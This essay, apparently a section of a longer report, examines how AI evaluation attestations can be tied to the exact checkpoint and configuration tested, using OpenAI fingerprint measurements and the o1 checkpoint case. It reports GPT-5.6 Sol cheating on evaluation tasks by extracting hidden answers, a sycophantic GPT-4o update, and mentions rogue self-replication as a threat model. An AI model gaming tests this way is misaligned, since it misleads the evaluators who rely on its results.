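# Binding an AI evaluation attestation to the exact model and configuration tested

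## What an evaluation attestation says, and about which system

An evaluation attestation is a signed statement in which an evaluator names the AI system it tested and states what it concluded. The evaluator may provide the detailed results with the statement or keep them secret. Most attestations concern the dangerous capabilities of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, such as whether a model could automate AI research or help a novice make a biological weapon. People who did not run the tests rely on the attestation when they decide whether to buy, deploy or regulate the system.

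The word "attestation" also has an older technical sense. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define hardware attestation as a mechanism in which hardware components supply cryptographically signed evidence of their identity, configuration and operating state. An evaluation attestation comes from an organisation, and usually the only signature is the organisation's name on a report or web page. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of governance tools for running AI systems, found that none of the three vendors it examined cryptographically signs evaluation results. Anyone relying on such results has to trust the developer to report honestly and completely.

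### Who issues these statements, and who reads them

Developers publish most safety results themselves, in documents called model reports, model cards or system cards that accompany a new model. Outside evaluators add their own findings. These evaluators include METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own; SecureBio, which works on biological risk; and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), outside evaluators have typically tested models through an API, which passes prompts to a model on the developer's machines and returns its answers.

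Demand for outside findings is growing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to use qualified independent evaluators, and an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party for a yearly compliance audit. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with four independent assessors for a first round of work inside the company. Regulators, companies that build on a model, other researchers and the public read these findings, but few of them will see the test logs.

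In June, METR (2026) published a statement about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that shows roughly what an attestation looks like. OpenAI gave METR API access to the model's final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version. (A checkpoint is the model's weights as saved at one moment of training; the weights are the learned numbers that, with the model's architecture, determine how it computes its outputs.) METR said it did not believe the model met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the statement, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

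### Why the results may stay secret

Publishing the details of a dangerous capability test can be dangerous. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) give as examples how to acquire chemical or biological weapons, how to accomplish the critical parts of an attack, and little-known facts about specific pathogens. They recommend that the developer leave such details out of its public report, give them to an independent party such as a government AI security institute, and publish that party's statement instead. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities from a system could also be sensitive to share. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise, in its safety policy, to publish summaries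 of capability reports "not including sensitive details".

Developers may also withhold evidence for commercial reasons. Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the information could speed up other AI developers. An evaluator can at least disclose how much redactions affect the support for its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, its redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

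Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of disclosure about an assessment: nothing, a statement that it took place, a summary report, and a detailed report with evidence. They warn that the bare statement could create a false sense of security, because readers may take a developer's participation as proof of good practice. An evaluation attestation without results lies between the bare statement and the summary report. It gives readers a conclusion but requires them to trust that there are good grounds for it.

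Secrecy of this kind makes it more important to know exactly which system the evaluator tested. A published score can help identify a system, though only weakly, because anyone with access to the product can run the same test and compare. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested compressed and uncompressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose weights Meta has made public. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, the uncompressed model answered 58.9% of questions correctly and the compressed one 51.4%. A customer who had read the higher score but measured the lower one would have good reason to ask whether the product was the same system the evaluator had tested.

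The check is crude, since the compressed model's own score moved between 48.6% and 52.6% across three set-ups, largely because of random sampling, and the uncompressed run also used a different context size. METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Models of quite different ability would fit inside that range. The check can still catch a gross mismatch, but only when the scores are published. If the published conclusion is only that the model fell below some threshold, every model below the threshold fits it equally well. Readers then have no scores that could reveal that a different model was tested, and only the name on the statement connects it to a product.

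### From training run to product

A name only weakly connects an attestation to the system tested, because developers build a released system in stages over months, and an evaluator may test it at any stage.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer starts from random weights and adjusts them until the model predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous collection of documents. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Testing it can help the developer forecast what the finished model will do, but hardly any user of the product will use the base model, and every later stage will change its behavior.

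Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or agent. The developer trains it further on example conversations, on human or automated ratings of its answers, and on tasks whose solutions a program can check. It learns to follow instructions, work through long problems and refuse some requests. The developer saves many checkpoints during this training. Each is a complete working model, and all of them may share one project name. Training can continue while an outside evaluator tests one checkpoint, so the release may use a later one, as happened with OpenAI's o1. McCaslin and colleagues point out that earlier versions may have substantially different capabilities, and often lesser ones. An early test is therefore more likely to understate the danger than to exaggerate it.

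The same training effort can also branch into variants, such as a helpful-only variant, which the developer trains to comply with requests, with little or no refusal training. Evaluators want this variant because a refusal hides what the model could have answered. The tested and released systems then differ on purpose, which can make the test more informative. According to Charnock and colleagues, outsiders have assessed pre-release checkpoints, helpful-only or rail-free variants, and models that developers use only internally. None of these need be the system the public later uses.

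Before serving a model to many users, a developer may compress it, usually by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. This saves memory and money but produces a new file with slightly different weights. Schnabl and colleagues treat compression as a separate step that needs its own proof that the new model was derived from the original. Their results also suggest that compression affects benchmarks unevenly, so the change in one score can't be inferred from the change in another. The MMLU score dropped by several points, while the share of test cases in which the model produced toxic output barely changed (2.4% compressed, 2.6% uncompressed).

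Around the weights the developer then builds the configuration, meaning everything else that can change the system's behavior:

- a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message;
- classifiers that block certain requests or answers;
- tools such as web search, and a scaffold, the program that gives the model memory and repeated turns so that it can act as an agent;
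- inference settings, such as how long the model may reason before it answers;
- routing, which may send different requests to different models.

An evaluator may have had all of these, some of them, or a different set. This difference can make the results misleading in either direction. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a model that fails to answer dangerous questions. The cause may be a lack of capability or a safety instruction in the system prompt, and an evaluator who knows the configuration can more easily tell which.

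A product that matches the tested system at launch can differ from it a week later. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model unusually agreeable, and the company withdrew the change within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that the label "GPT-4o" stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not know whether their findings still held. Other companies may also host the model under the same name in a compressed or modified form, so whether a product matches the tested system can depend on whose servers it runs on.

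### Two claims in one sentence

Ristea and Mavroudis observe that any claim of the form "this system has property P" contains two assertions. The test claim is that somebody tested a system and it showed P, and the identity claim is that the system you use under this name is the one that was tested. They call a claim bound when a later reader can reliably tell from its identifier exactly which system it was about.

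The test claim can be wrong even when the identity claim is right. METR knew what it was testing with GPT-5.6 Sol as well as an outsider usually can, since OpenAI had described one of the two versions as the final checkpoint. But the model cheated often, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and METR's estimate depended on how it treated the cheating. The estimate was the 11.3 hours already mentioned if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, if the cheating attempts were discarded. METR considered none of these figures robust. It based its conclusion about the threshold on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the general trend in AI capabilities. An exact record of the checkpoint would not have corrected an error in that judgement.

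The reverse failure can occur even when the testing is sound. An evaluator carefully examines one checkpoint and reaches a correct conclusion, but the developer releases something else. Ristea and Mavroudis treat routine maintenance as the baseline cause and deliberate concealment as a further case, and Schnabl and colleagues mention accidents, such as deploying the wrong version of a model. From outside, the two failures are hard to tell apart. If a researcher repeats a test on the product and gets a worse result, the original test may have been bad, the new one may use a different method, or the system may have changed, and the product's name is not enough to determine which.

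Some findings deliberately cover a group of systems, so the identity claim describes the group. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic argument in May about the risk from "Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers "July 15th models". An earlier argument, reviewed in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and future models within a specified scope. Such wording is sensible when a company runs many models at once, but readers must then determine which models belong to the group. Deciding whether a model is "less capable" requires a separate measurement, and a date is useful only to someone who has a list of the models that existed on that day.

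### The case of Model K

Suppose that in March an outside evaluator tests a model that its developer calls Model K, then signs one sentence: "Model K does not reach threshold T." T is a level of dangerous capability at which the developer has promised stronger protections. The scores stay secret. In April, the developer ships a product called Model K.

A customer who reads the sentence in April cannot tell from it:

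- which checkpoint the evaluator tested, and whether training continued afterwards;
- whether the product runs those same weights or a compressed copy of them;
- whether the tested model had learned to refuse dangerous requests, in which case a low result may reflect refusals and not a lack of ability;
- whether filters stood between the evaluator and the model, and whether the same filters protect the product;
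- what tools the model had, and how much time and computation it could spend on each task;
- whether "Model K" is one system, or several that share a name across price tiers, regions or hosting companies;
- whether the developer has changed anything since launch.

The evaluator may not know all the answers either. "Model K" is the label that the developer gave to an API connection, and an evaluator with no other access cannot confirm in April that the public product is what it tested in March. The answers matter a great deal to the customer, because the same seven-word statement could describe very different tests. A finding from a helpful-only variant of the final checkpoint, tested with good tools and plenty of time, probably carries over to a product with more restrictions. A finding from an early checkpoint behind strict filters hardly carries over.

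## Model names and version strings as identifiers

Software engineers dealt with a version of the Model K problem long ago. When someone finds a security flaw in a program, the public record of the flaw lists the affected versions, so anyone running the program can check whether theirs is on the list. The record is useful because a published version normally doesn't change. Ristea and Mavroudis ask what the name of a hosted model, which customers use over the internet while it runs on a company's servers, would need to be useful in the same way.

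They answer with three definitions and compare model names with the labels in Git, which programmers use to record changes to their code. A commit is a saved state of a project, and Git has several ways to refer to one. A branch, such as `main`, is a label that moves to the newest commit each time someone adds one. A tag, such as `v2.0`, is a label for one commit, usually marking a release, though the project's maintainers can move or delete it. A commit hash is a string that Git computes from the commit's content, so different content gets a different hash.

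### Resolution, stability and bound claims

A *resolution* is a mapping from names to the things they lead to:

r: I → S ∪ {⊥}

Here, I is a set of identifiers and ⊥ means "nothing". S is the set of possible systems, each consisting of particular weights with a particular configuration around them. Ristea and Mavroudis call this combination a "system configuration". In Git, the repository resolves `main` to the newest commit, `v2.0` to the commit with that tag, a hash to the one commit with that content, and a deleted tag to ⊥. For a hosted model, the developer's servers resolve the identifier. When a customer addresses a request to `gpt-4o`, the servers determine which weights, system prompt, filters, software and hardware will handle it. A programmer can inspect the commit, but the customer sees only the model's answer and whatever else the developer chooses to send.

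*Stability* depends on where and when people will use the name. Let C be a context, such as a period of time, a region or a group of users, and let r(i; c) be the system that identifier i leads to on occasion c in C. The resolution is stable for i over C, written stable(r, i, C), if r(i; c) is the same system on every occasion. It is unstable if the name leads to "more than one materially different configuration". The branch `main` is stable over an afternoon without commits but unstable over a month of active work. The tag is stable as long as the maintainers follow the convention of not moving it. The hash is stable over any context, by construction. A hosted model's name can lead to different systems for different users as well as at different times, because developers release updates gradually, test two versions on different customers at once, and apply different rules by country or account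 type.

A claim about the system identified by i, for use in context C, is *bound* if stable(r, i, C) holds and r(i) is not ⊥. An unbound claim may still be true of the system the evaluator tested, but later readers can't reliably identify that system from the name. Suppose an auditor reports that nobody can bypass a program's login page. If the report names only `main`, the claim becomes unbound at the next commit, even though the audited commit still exists. If it names `v2.0`, the claim stays bound until someone moves the tag. If it gives the hash, the claim stays bound wherever a copy of the commit survives. If the program is a hosted model identified by its public name, the claim is bound only if the developer kept the system fixed throughout the context, which the reader can't check.

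For an attestation, the context has to include the day of the test. If Model K's developer never changed the product after the April launch, the name would be stable from April onwards. That would not help the customer if the evaluator had tested something else in March.

The condition about ⊥ deals with names that no longer work, which are stable only in the trivial sense that they always lead to nothing. Such names are common. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that the provider had withdrawn four of the eight hosted variants behind its results a month after the measurements. Of the fifteen models the study had originally named, ten were no longer available. A request for a withdrawn model at least returns an error, which in this case included a retirement date, whereas a name that now leads to a different model returns an ordinary answer.

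### Aliases, dated versions and fingerprints

Four kinds of identifier are in use for hosted models, and they differ in how much they fix.

The product name that users see in a menu or an announcement, such as GPT-4o or GPT-6 Sol, can cover several versions of a model at several settings.

An alias is a model name that customers use in API requests and that the developer repoints to newer versions. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the company changed the model behind `chat-latest` on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November. Each time, OpenAI recommended other models for production use. An alias can also stand for one member of a model family. For example, OpenAI routes requests for `gpt-5.6` to `gpt-5.6-sol`.

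A dated version string, such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, is closer to a Git tag. OpenAI documents these strings as fixed versions, but customers depend on the company to keep them fixed.

A backend fingerprint is a short code, such as `fp_b28b39ffa8`, that OpenAI's servers return with an answer to describe the system that produced it. It looks like a commit hash, but customers cannot compute it or use it to request the same system again.

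The usual advice is to prefer dated versions. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common flaws in programs built on language models, includes the use of a moving alias and suggests replacing `gpt-4o` with `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`. According to the paper, this advice should last because the major providers all distinguish moving aliases from fixed versions. However, OpenAI's changelog entries announcing GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna list only undated names. A customer can't tell from an undated name alone whether it is an alias or a fixed version.

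Researchers still publish results under aliases. *From Mutation to Medication* (2026), a study of whether language models take account of genetic resistance to drugs, called its hosted models by undated aliases, so the versions that answered can no longer be identified. It relies instead on the collection dates and the published raw responses. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of pitfalls in security research on language models, also accepts an access date as one way to specify a model. A date helps, but only someone with the developer's deployment records can identify the system from an alias and a date, and only if the alias pointed to a single system that day. An evaluator also cannot publish the raw responses if the attestation is meant to keep them secret.

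### When the name stays and the model changes

OpenAI traced GPT-4o's unusual agreeableness in April 2025 to a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval. A customer who tested the model before that update and again after OpenAI reversed it might have found no difference. Two matching tests therefore do not establish that the system stayed the same between them.

Regulators have run into the same difficulty. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's model Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a coalition of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. Ristea and Mavroudis note that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI later deployed as a fix.

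The same name can also refer to two models on the same day. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users an updated GPT-5.6 Sol, while users of Codex, its coding product, stayed on the earlier version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the update, labels the updated version "August" and the earlier one "July". In any context that includes both ChatGPT and Codex, the name needs the month attached to be a usable identifier. METR had published its statement about GPT-5.6 Sol in June, so someone who read it in mid-August and then selected GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT was using a later version than the one METR had assessed.

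The same card shows how far versions under one name can differ. OpenAI ran three versions of an older model, GPT-5.5 Instant, on deliberately difficult prompts and measured the share of answers that did not violate its policies. For prompts about gore, the original version scored 0.604, the May update 0.797 and the June update 0.827. For self-harm in long simulated conversations, the score rose from 0.852 in May to 0.967 in June. OpenAI cautions that scores vary somewhat between runs, but a score for "GPT-5.5 Instant" with no month could be far from the score of the version in use.

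OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna through its API on 22 September 2026. Three days later, it fixed a bug in how both models encoded images and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations, but it kept the names `gpt-6-sol` and `gpt-6-luna`. On 7 October it published a new card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), whose full title keeps both product names and adds only "October 2026 update". OpenAI's changelog for that day lists a new model behind `chat-latest` but no change to `gpt-6-sol` or `gpt-6-luna`. That would fit the August pattern, in which ChatGPT received a new version and other products kept the old one, but neither the title nor the changelog confirms it. A result reported in late September for "GPT-6 Sol" may therefore concern a different model from the one in the October card.

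Public changelogs make these cases easier to sort out. A reader who knows that an evaluator tested `gpt-6-sol` with images on 23 September can see from the changelog that the test came before the fix. A name and a date could bind a claim reasonably well if developers logged every change that mattered, but outsiders would still be relying on developers to do so.

### Measuring the fingerprint

Researchers at first hoped that the backend fingerprint would remove this dependence on names. *Towards Evaluation Guidelines for Empirical Studies involving LLMs* (November 2024) recommended reporting the fingerprint with the dated version, saying that this gives "clarity on the exact model and runtime environment". *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) cautioned that the fingerprint is only meant to reveal changes, that it changes frequently,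 and that nobody can go back to an earlier one.

OpenAI describes the field, `system_fingerprint`, as an identifier for the combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings that generated an answer. According to its guide, the value changes when a customer changes the request settings or when OpenAI updates the numerical configuration of its infrastructure, which "may happen a few times a year". A customer who keeps the fingerprint, the settings and the random seed the same should get mostly identical answers. (The seed is a number that fixes the random choices a model makes while writing.)

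*AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, gave an early sign that the field changes far more often. It reported two different fingerprints in four calls to `gpt-3.5-turbo`, and the same two under the dated name `gpt-3.5-turbo-0125`.

Ristea and Mavroudis measured this on a much larger scale. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 fingerprints from six OpenAI model names, two of them aliases and four dated versions. They sent each name 116 batches of 100 requests, about two batches a day. Every request came from the same US account and internet address, and used the same prompt, the same seed and a temperature of 0, at which a model always picks the most likely next word. Because everything on the customer's side was held constant, any variation had to come from OpenAI's side.

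| Model name | Kind of name | Distinct fingerprints in 11,600 requests | Share of the most common one |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | dated version | 37 | 18.8% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | dated version | 77 | 14.8% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | dated version | 129 | 10.2% |
| `gpt-4o` | alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | dated version | 163 | 8.4% |
| `gpt-4.1` | alias | 223 | 7.2% |

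Fingerprints were slightly more consistent for the dated names than for the aliases. But even for the most consistent dated name, the most common fingerprint appeared in fewer than one in five answers.

They also compared the sets of fingerprints returned for different model names. The alias `gpt-4o` shared 121 values with `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, about 88% of the alias's set and 94% of the dated version's. This fits OpenAI's documentation that the alias pointed to the August 2024 version at the time. The May and November 2024 versions of `gpt-4o` shared no fingerprints with each other or with any other name. The alias `gpt-4.1` shared 156 values with `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`, 70% of the alias's set and about 96% of the dated version's.

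### What the counts establish

Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the fingerprint cannot serve as a stable reference, and their data support this. If an attestation used one fingerprint as its identifier, a later customer might see that fingerprint in one answer out of ten and could not request it.

The field combines weights, infrastructure and other settings in one code, so a new value shows that something changed but not whether it was the model. The 223 values for `gpt-4.1` in two months probably arose because OpenAI spread requests over many groups of servers with different hardware or software and updated those groups often, not because it served 223 different sets of weights. Such groups may round numbers slightly differently, which occasionally leads a model to choose a different word, but the model may still perform equally well on any test. The forum developer's two values in four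 calls also look more like two groups of servers than two models.

The counts don't show that the models stayed the same, either. A change of weights under a dated name would presumably also have produced new fingerprints, and nobody could have told them apart from the rest. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the answers to see whether they differ more between fingerprints than between repeated requests with the same fingerprint. Ristea and Mavroudis counted the fingerprints but do not report such a comparison. Behavioral tests of served models address that problem.

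The overlaps suggest that the field carries some information about the model. The May and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o shared no values, which would be unlikely if the values had nothing to do with the version. A fingerprint may therefore help to tell versions apart, even though no version has a fingerprint of its own. For GPT-4.1, the alias returned 67 values that never appeared under the dated name, while the dated name returned only 7 that never appeared under the alias. Those two numbers should have been closer if both names had led to the same servers in the same proportions. The alias may have reached some servers that the dated name did not, or the batches may have run at different times.

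Ristea and Mavroudis found that OpenAI had marked the fingerprint field as deprecated and left it out of its newer Responses API. GPT-6 Astra supports tool use only through the Responses API, so an evaluator who tests that model as an agent would receive no fingerprint.

### When is a difference material?

A name is defined as stable if it leads to the same system every time, and unstable if it leads to materially different ones. A name that leads to systems with only trivial differences is neither. Whether the fingerprint data show that the six OpenAI names were unstable therefore depends on which differences count as material.

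If every difference counts, all six names were unstable, and so is probably every large hosted service. This standard would be hard to meet even on a researcher's own computer, because open models with identical settings do not always give consistent outputs, as the *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* point out. It would also treat the GPT-4o update the same as sending a request to a different rack of servers, so it would not help a customer determine whether an attestation still applies.

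Counting only weight changes would be too lenient. OpenAI described the September problem with GPT-6 Sol and Luna as an image-encoding bug and did not mention new weights, but it thought the effect was large enough to recommend new evaluations.

A better reading is that a difference is material if it could change whether the claim is true. Ristea and Mavroudis point towards this reading when they limit S to systems relevant to some class of claims, and when they include any component that "may materially affect the evaluated behavior". The image fix is material to a claim about how well GPT-6 Sol reads X-rays, but almost certainly immaterial to a claim about its answers to written chemistry questions. The GPT-4o update mattered a great deal for claims about flattery and probably very little for claims about writing malware. Whether a model name is stable therefore depends on the claim being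 attested.

Nobody knows whether a change affects a dangerous capability until somebody repeats the test, and customers rely on an attestation so that they don't have to. OpenAI repeated its capability tests for the August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, and gave them the same risk ratings as the July versions. Before those tests, anyone could say only that the ratings might have changed. The word "may" in the definition lets evaluators presume that some kinds of change are material, such as new or compressed weights, a new system prompt, or different filters or tools. They could presume that a move to other hardware is immaterial unless a spot check suggests otherwise. Some retests would be unnecessary, but that seems better than relying on an attestation for a system it no longer describes.

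If a developer compares each version only with the one before, a series of minor updates can produce a very different system without any single update counting as material. In a small-scale example, the June update to GPT-5.5 Instant had a gore score only 0.03 above the May update's but 0.22 above the original's. The comparison should always be with the system that the evaluator tested.

A reader cannot make this judgement alone when the scores are secret, because the published sentence about Model K is the same whether the model fell far short of threshold T or just short of it. In the first case the model could improve considerably and stay below T, while in the second a minor update might take it across. The evaluator knows the margin but usually does not hear about later changes, and the developer knows about the changes but has a commercial interest in calling them minor. California's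 SB 53, as Ristea and Mavroudis describe it, requires developers to disclose and justify any "substantial modification" to their systems, but in practice the developer first decides whether a modification is substantial.

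## Checkpoints: when the tested model is not the released one

A developer that releases a later checkpoint than the one evaluators tested has to argue that the earlier result still applies. OpenAI made this argument for o1, whose published scores some readers thought were too low.

### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1, the successor to o1-preview, on 5 December 2024. It was a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Its system card, dated the same day, covered OpenAI's own checks on everyday safety (such as whether the model refuses harmful requests), work by outside testers, and "preparedness" tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI rated o1 a medium risk for persuasion and for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a low risk for cybersecurity and autonomous action.

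Mowshowitz (2024), in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, collected the exchange that followed. The analyst Dylan Patel noticed that o1 did worse than o1-preview on many of OpenAI's own benchmarks, and suspected that OpenAI had compressed the model too far or cut its thinking time. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon said that OpenAI had run the preparedness tests on an earlier checkpoint that did not follow instructions as well, and that the released model was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way".

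In the version of the card online on 6 December, OpenAI (2024) introduced its tests without naming the checkpoints used. It said only that the tests concerned "the full family of o1 models" and that exact numbers for the production model "may vary slightly" with system updates, final parameters, the system prompt and other factors. A later version of the passage, preserved in a reposted copy under the heading *Scope of testing*, names two checkpoints. OpenAI ran the everyday safety, chain-of-thought and multilingual tests on `o1-dec5-release`. The preparedness tests behind the risk ratings used `o1-near-final-checkpoint`, which OpenAI did not release. The external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, used the same unreleased checkpoint.

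OpenAI justified this in two sentences, saying that the later training had made incremental improvements to how well the same base model followed formats and instructions, and that OpenAI had "determined that prior frontier testing results are applicable".

Mowshowitz objected that the card OpenAI released alongside o1, and labelled as o1's, was for a substantially weaker model, when its purpose was to establish whether o1 was dangerous. Roon defended OpenAI by saying that fast progress meant it had to write many more cards, and that the preparedness tests were meant to certify that models are not dangerous, not to show off what they can do. But a weaker checkpoint is a worse choice for certifying safety than for showing off abilities, because it understates the danger.

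The vague wording also led Mowshowitz to make two mistakes. He attributed o1's poor results on StrongReject, a test of resistance to jailbreaks, to the earlier checkpoint, but OpenAI later said they came from the released one. He also assumed that METR had tested the final o1. METR replied that it had tested an earlier checkpoint, not the released o1 or o1 pro, a version that uses more computation on each answer. Mowshowitz had asked OpenAI on 11 December which parts of the card described the released model, and two days later he had received no substantive answer. The American and British AI safety institutes had also tested what OpenAI called "a version of the o1 model", which could mean either checkpoint.

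### The argument for carrying a result over

Call the tested checkpoint A and the released one B. OpenAI's reasoning about o1 can be set out as follows:

1. A lacks the dangerous capability.
2. B is A plus some light post-training.
3. Light post-training does not add the capability.
4. Therefore B lacks the capability.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true, but each is open to doubt.

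The evidence that A lacks the capability is that A failed to show it in a test. A METR researcher, discussing o1, pointed out that one successful prompt proves a model can do something, whereas failing to find one proves little, because nobody can try every reasonable prompt. In the o1 card, OpenAI similarly called its preparedness results a lower bound on the potential risks.

Only the developer knows whether B is A plus light post-training, and "light" has no agreed measure. It could refer to the computation used, the number of training examples, or the size of the change in behavior. OpenAI described the o1 training by what it improved, so readers learn little about what else it may have changed. An evaluator could use a checklist to ask the developer what training separates the two checkpoints. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI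 answered before releasing GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

Whether light post-training can add a capability depends on what "capability" means. If it means what the model knows and could do under ideal conditions, the premise that light post-training adds none is plausible, since a short round of training on formatting probably doesn't teach a model much virology. But "capability" can also mean how well the model performs in a given test, which formatting can affect a great deal. The argument that test results carry over to the released model needs a single meaning throughout, yet testing a checkpoint directly measures only performance, while the premise is most plausible for underlying knowledge.

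The o1 case shows why performance can change between checkpoints. METR tested o1 as an agent, using a scaffold that passed the model's commands to a computer and returned the results. A command in the wrong format would fail even if the model's plan was good. METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, including failures to use the provided tools correctly. It had not been told which tool formats OpenAI had used in training. OpenAI then improved the model's ability to follow formats and instructions, which an agent needs to avoid such failures.

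A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose A solves 40 of 100 tasks, and 70% of its 60 failures, or 42, are spurious. From work on earlier models, the METR researcher estimated that about half of the problems METR classes as spurious take little effort to fix. If the later training fixed half of the 42, B could solve up to 61 tasks with no new knowledge. The real gain would probably be smaller, since a model that issues valid commands can still get the task wrong.

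For at least one test, OpenAI's own employee contradicted the premise. Roon expected the released o1 to beat the earlier checkpoint on a machine learning engineering benchmark that was among the preparedness tests. That doesn't make OpenAI's risk rating wrong, because a model can improve and still be far from dangerous. It does mean that the argument should allow for some improvement. Let s_A and s_B be the scores of the two checkpoints, T the score at which the capability becomes dangerous, and δ the largest gain that the later training could plausibly have produced. The result carries over if

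s_B ≤ s_A + δ < T.

This version needs an estimate of δ and a margin between s_A and T that is larger than δ. OpenAI gave neither when it explained why the o1 results still applied. An evaluator that keeps its scores secret could still state what gain it allowed for and whether the result would hold after that gain.

### How much late training changes a model

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared models on an index of cyber capabilities and found a large difference between two versions of Anthropic's model, both called Claude Mythos Preview. One was an early internal checkpoint, and the other was released in April 2026 to participants in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The April version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The early one was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was two to three months ahead. The difference between the two versions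 was therefore roughly four or five months of normal progress.

Some benchmark results came from the early version, and Epoch AI thinks this explains part of a public disagreement about whether Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5. People on both sides may have been right about the checkpoint they had in mind. If Anthropic did a lot of training between the two versions, the case is compatible with the premise about light post-training, but readers couldn't tell from the shared name how much training there had been. Similarly, METR (2026) reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 generally outperformed "an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview" on difficult software tasks, which doesn't establish that Mythos 5 outperformed the version Anthropic had released.

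A test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that a model's knowledge changes less than its behavior from one pre-release variant to another. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), four variants scored between about 59% and 62% on a virology exam, counting only the questions they answered. But on a task about evading DNA order screening, an early variant refused 2.1% of requests and an updated one refused 100%, both without biological classifiers. An evaluator could reasonably have used the early variant's virology score for the updated variant, but its refusal rate would have been badly wrong.

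SecureBio also describes all its variants as having "the same underlying model checkpoint". Since the refusals changed while the classifiers stayed off, OpenAI must have changed something else, perhaps the model's instructions or a small amount of training. Two systems described as sharing a checkpoint can therefore still differ in ways that affect the result.

### What a short repeat test adds

An evaluator who has tested A thoroughly can run a small part of the same test on B, to measure the effects of post-training instead of assuming them. This second test is also useful if the developer has described the training inaccurately, because the evaluator is testing B itself.

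Suppose the evaluator runs the same 50 tasks on both checkpoints. B solves four tasks that A failed and fails three that A solved. The net gain is one task, or 2 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 12. With 200 tasks and the same proportions, the interval would run from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 7. The 50-task test can therefore rule out a gain of 20 points but not one of 10, so whether it is large enough depends on how close A came to the threshold.

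The choice of tasks matters as much as their number. For o1, the most informative tasks to repeat would have been agent tasks that the earlier checkpoint had failed because of malformed commands or misread instructions. Repeating multiple-choice questions might have shown no change and given false reassurance.

Repeating the test on B doesn't correct for poor testing of A. If the original scaffold works poorly with both checkpoints, both will score too low. B may also need a different scaffold to perform at its best, and METR had seen substantial gains on o1-preview from only a few days of scaffold work.

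METR combined the two kinds of evidence when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It had already concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and operates outside human control. For the new model, METR judged that there had been "no risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives". It also measured the length of software task that the model could complete half the time. The result was about 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, which METR considered in line with the existing trend. METR could reuse its earlier conclusion because it had said in advance what sort of development the conclusion covered, and had then checked that the new model fit that description.

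### Claude Opus 4 and the untested repair

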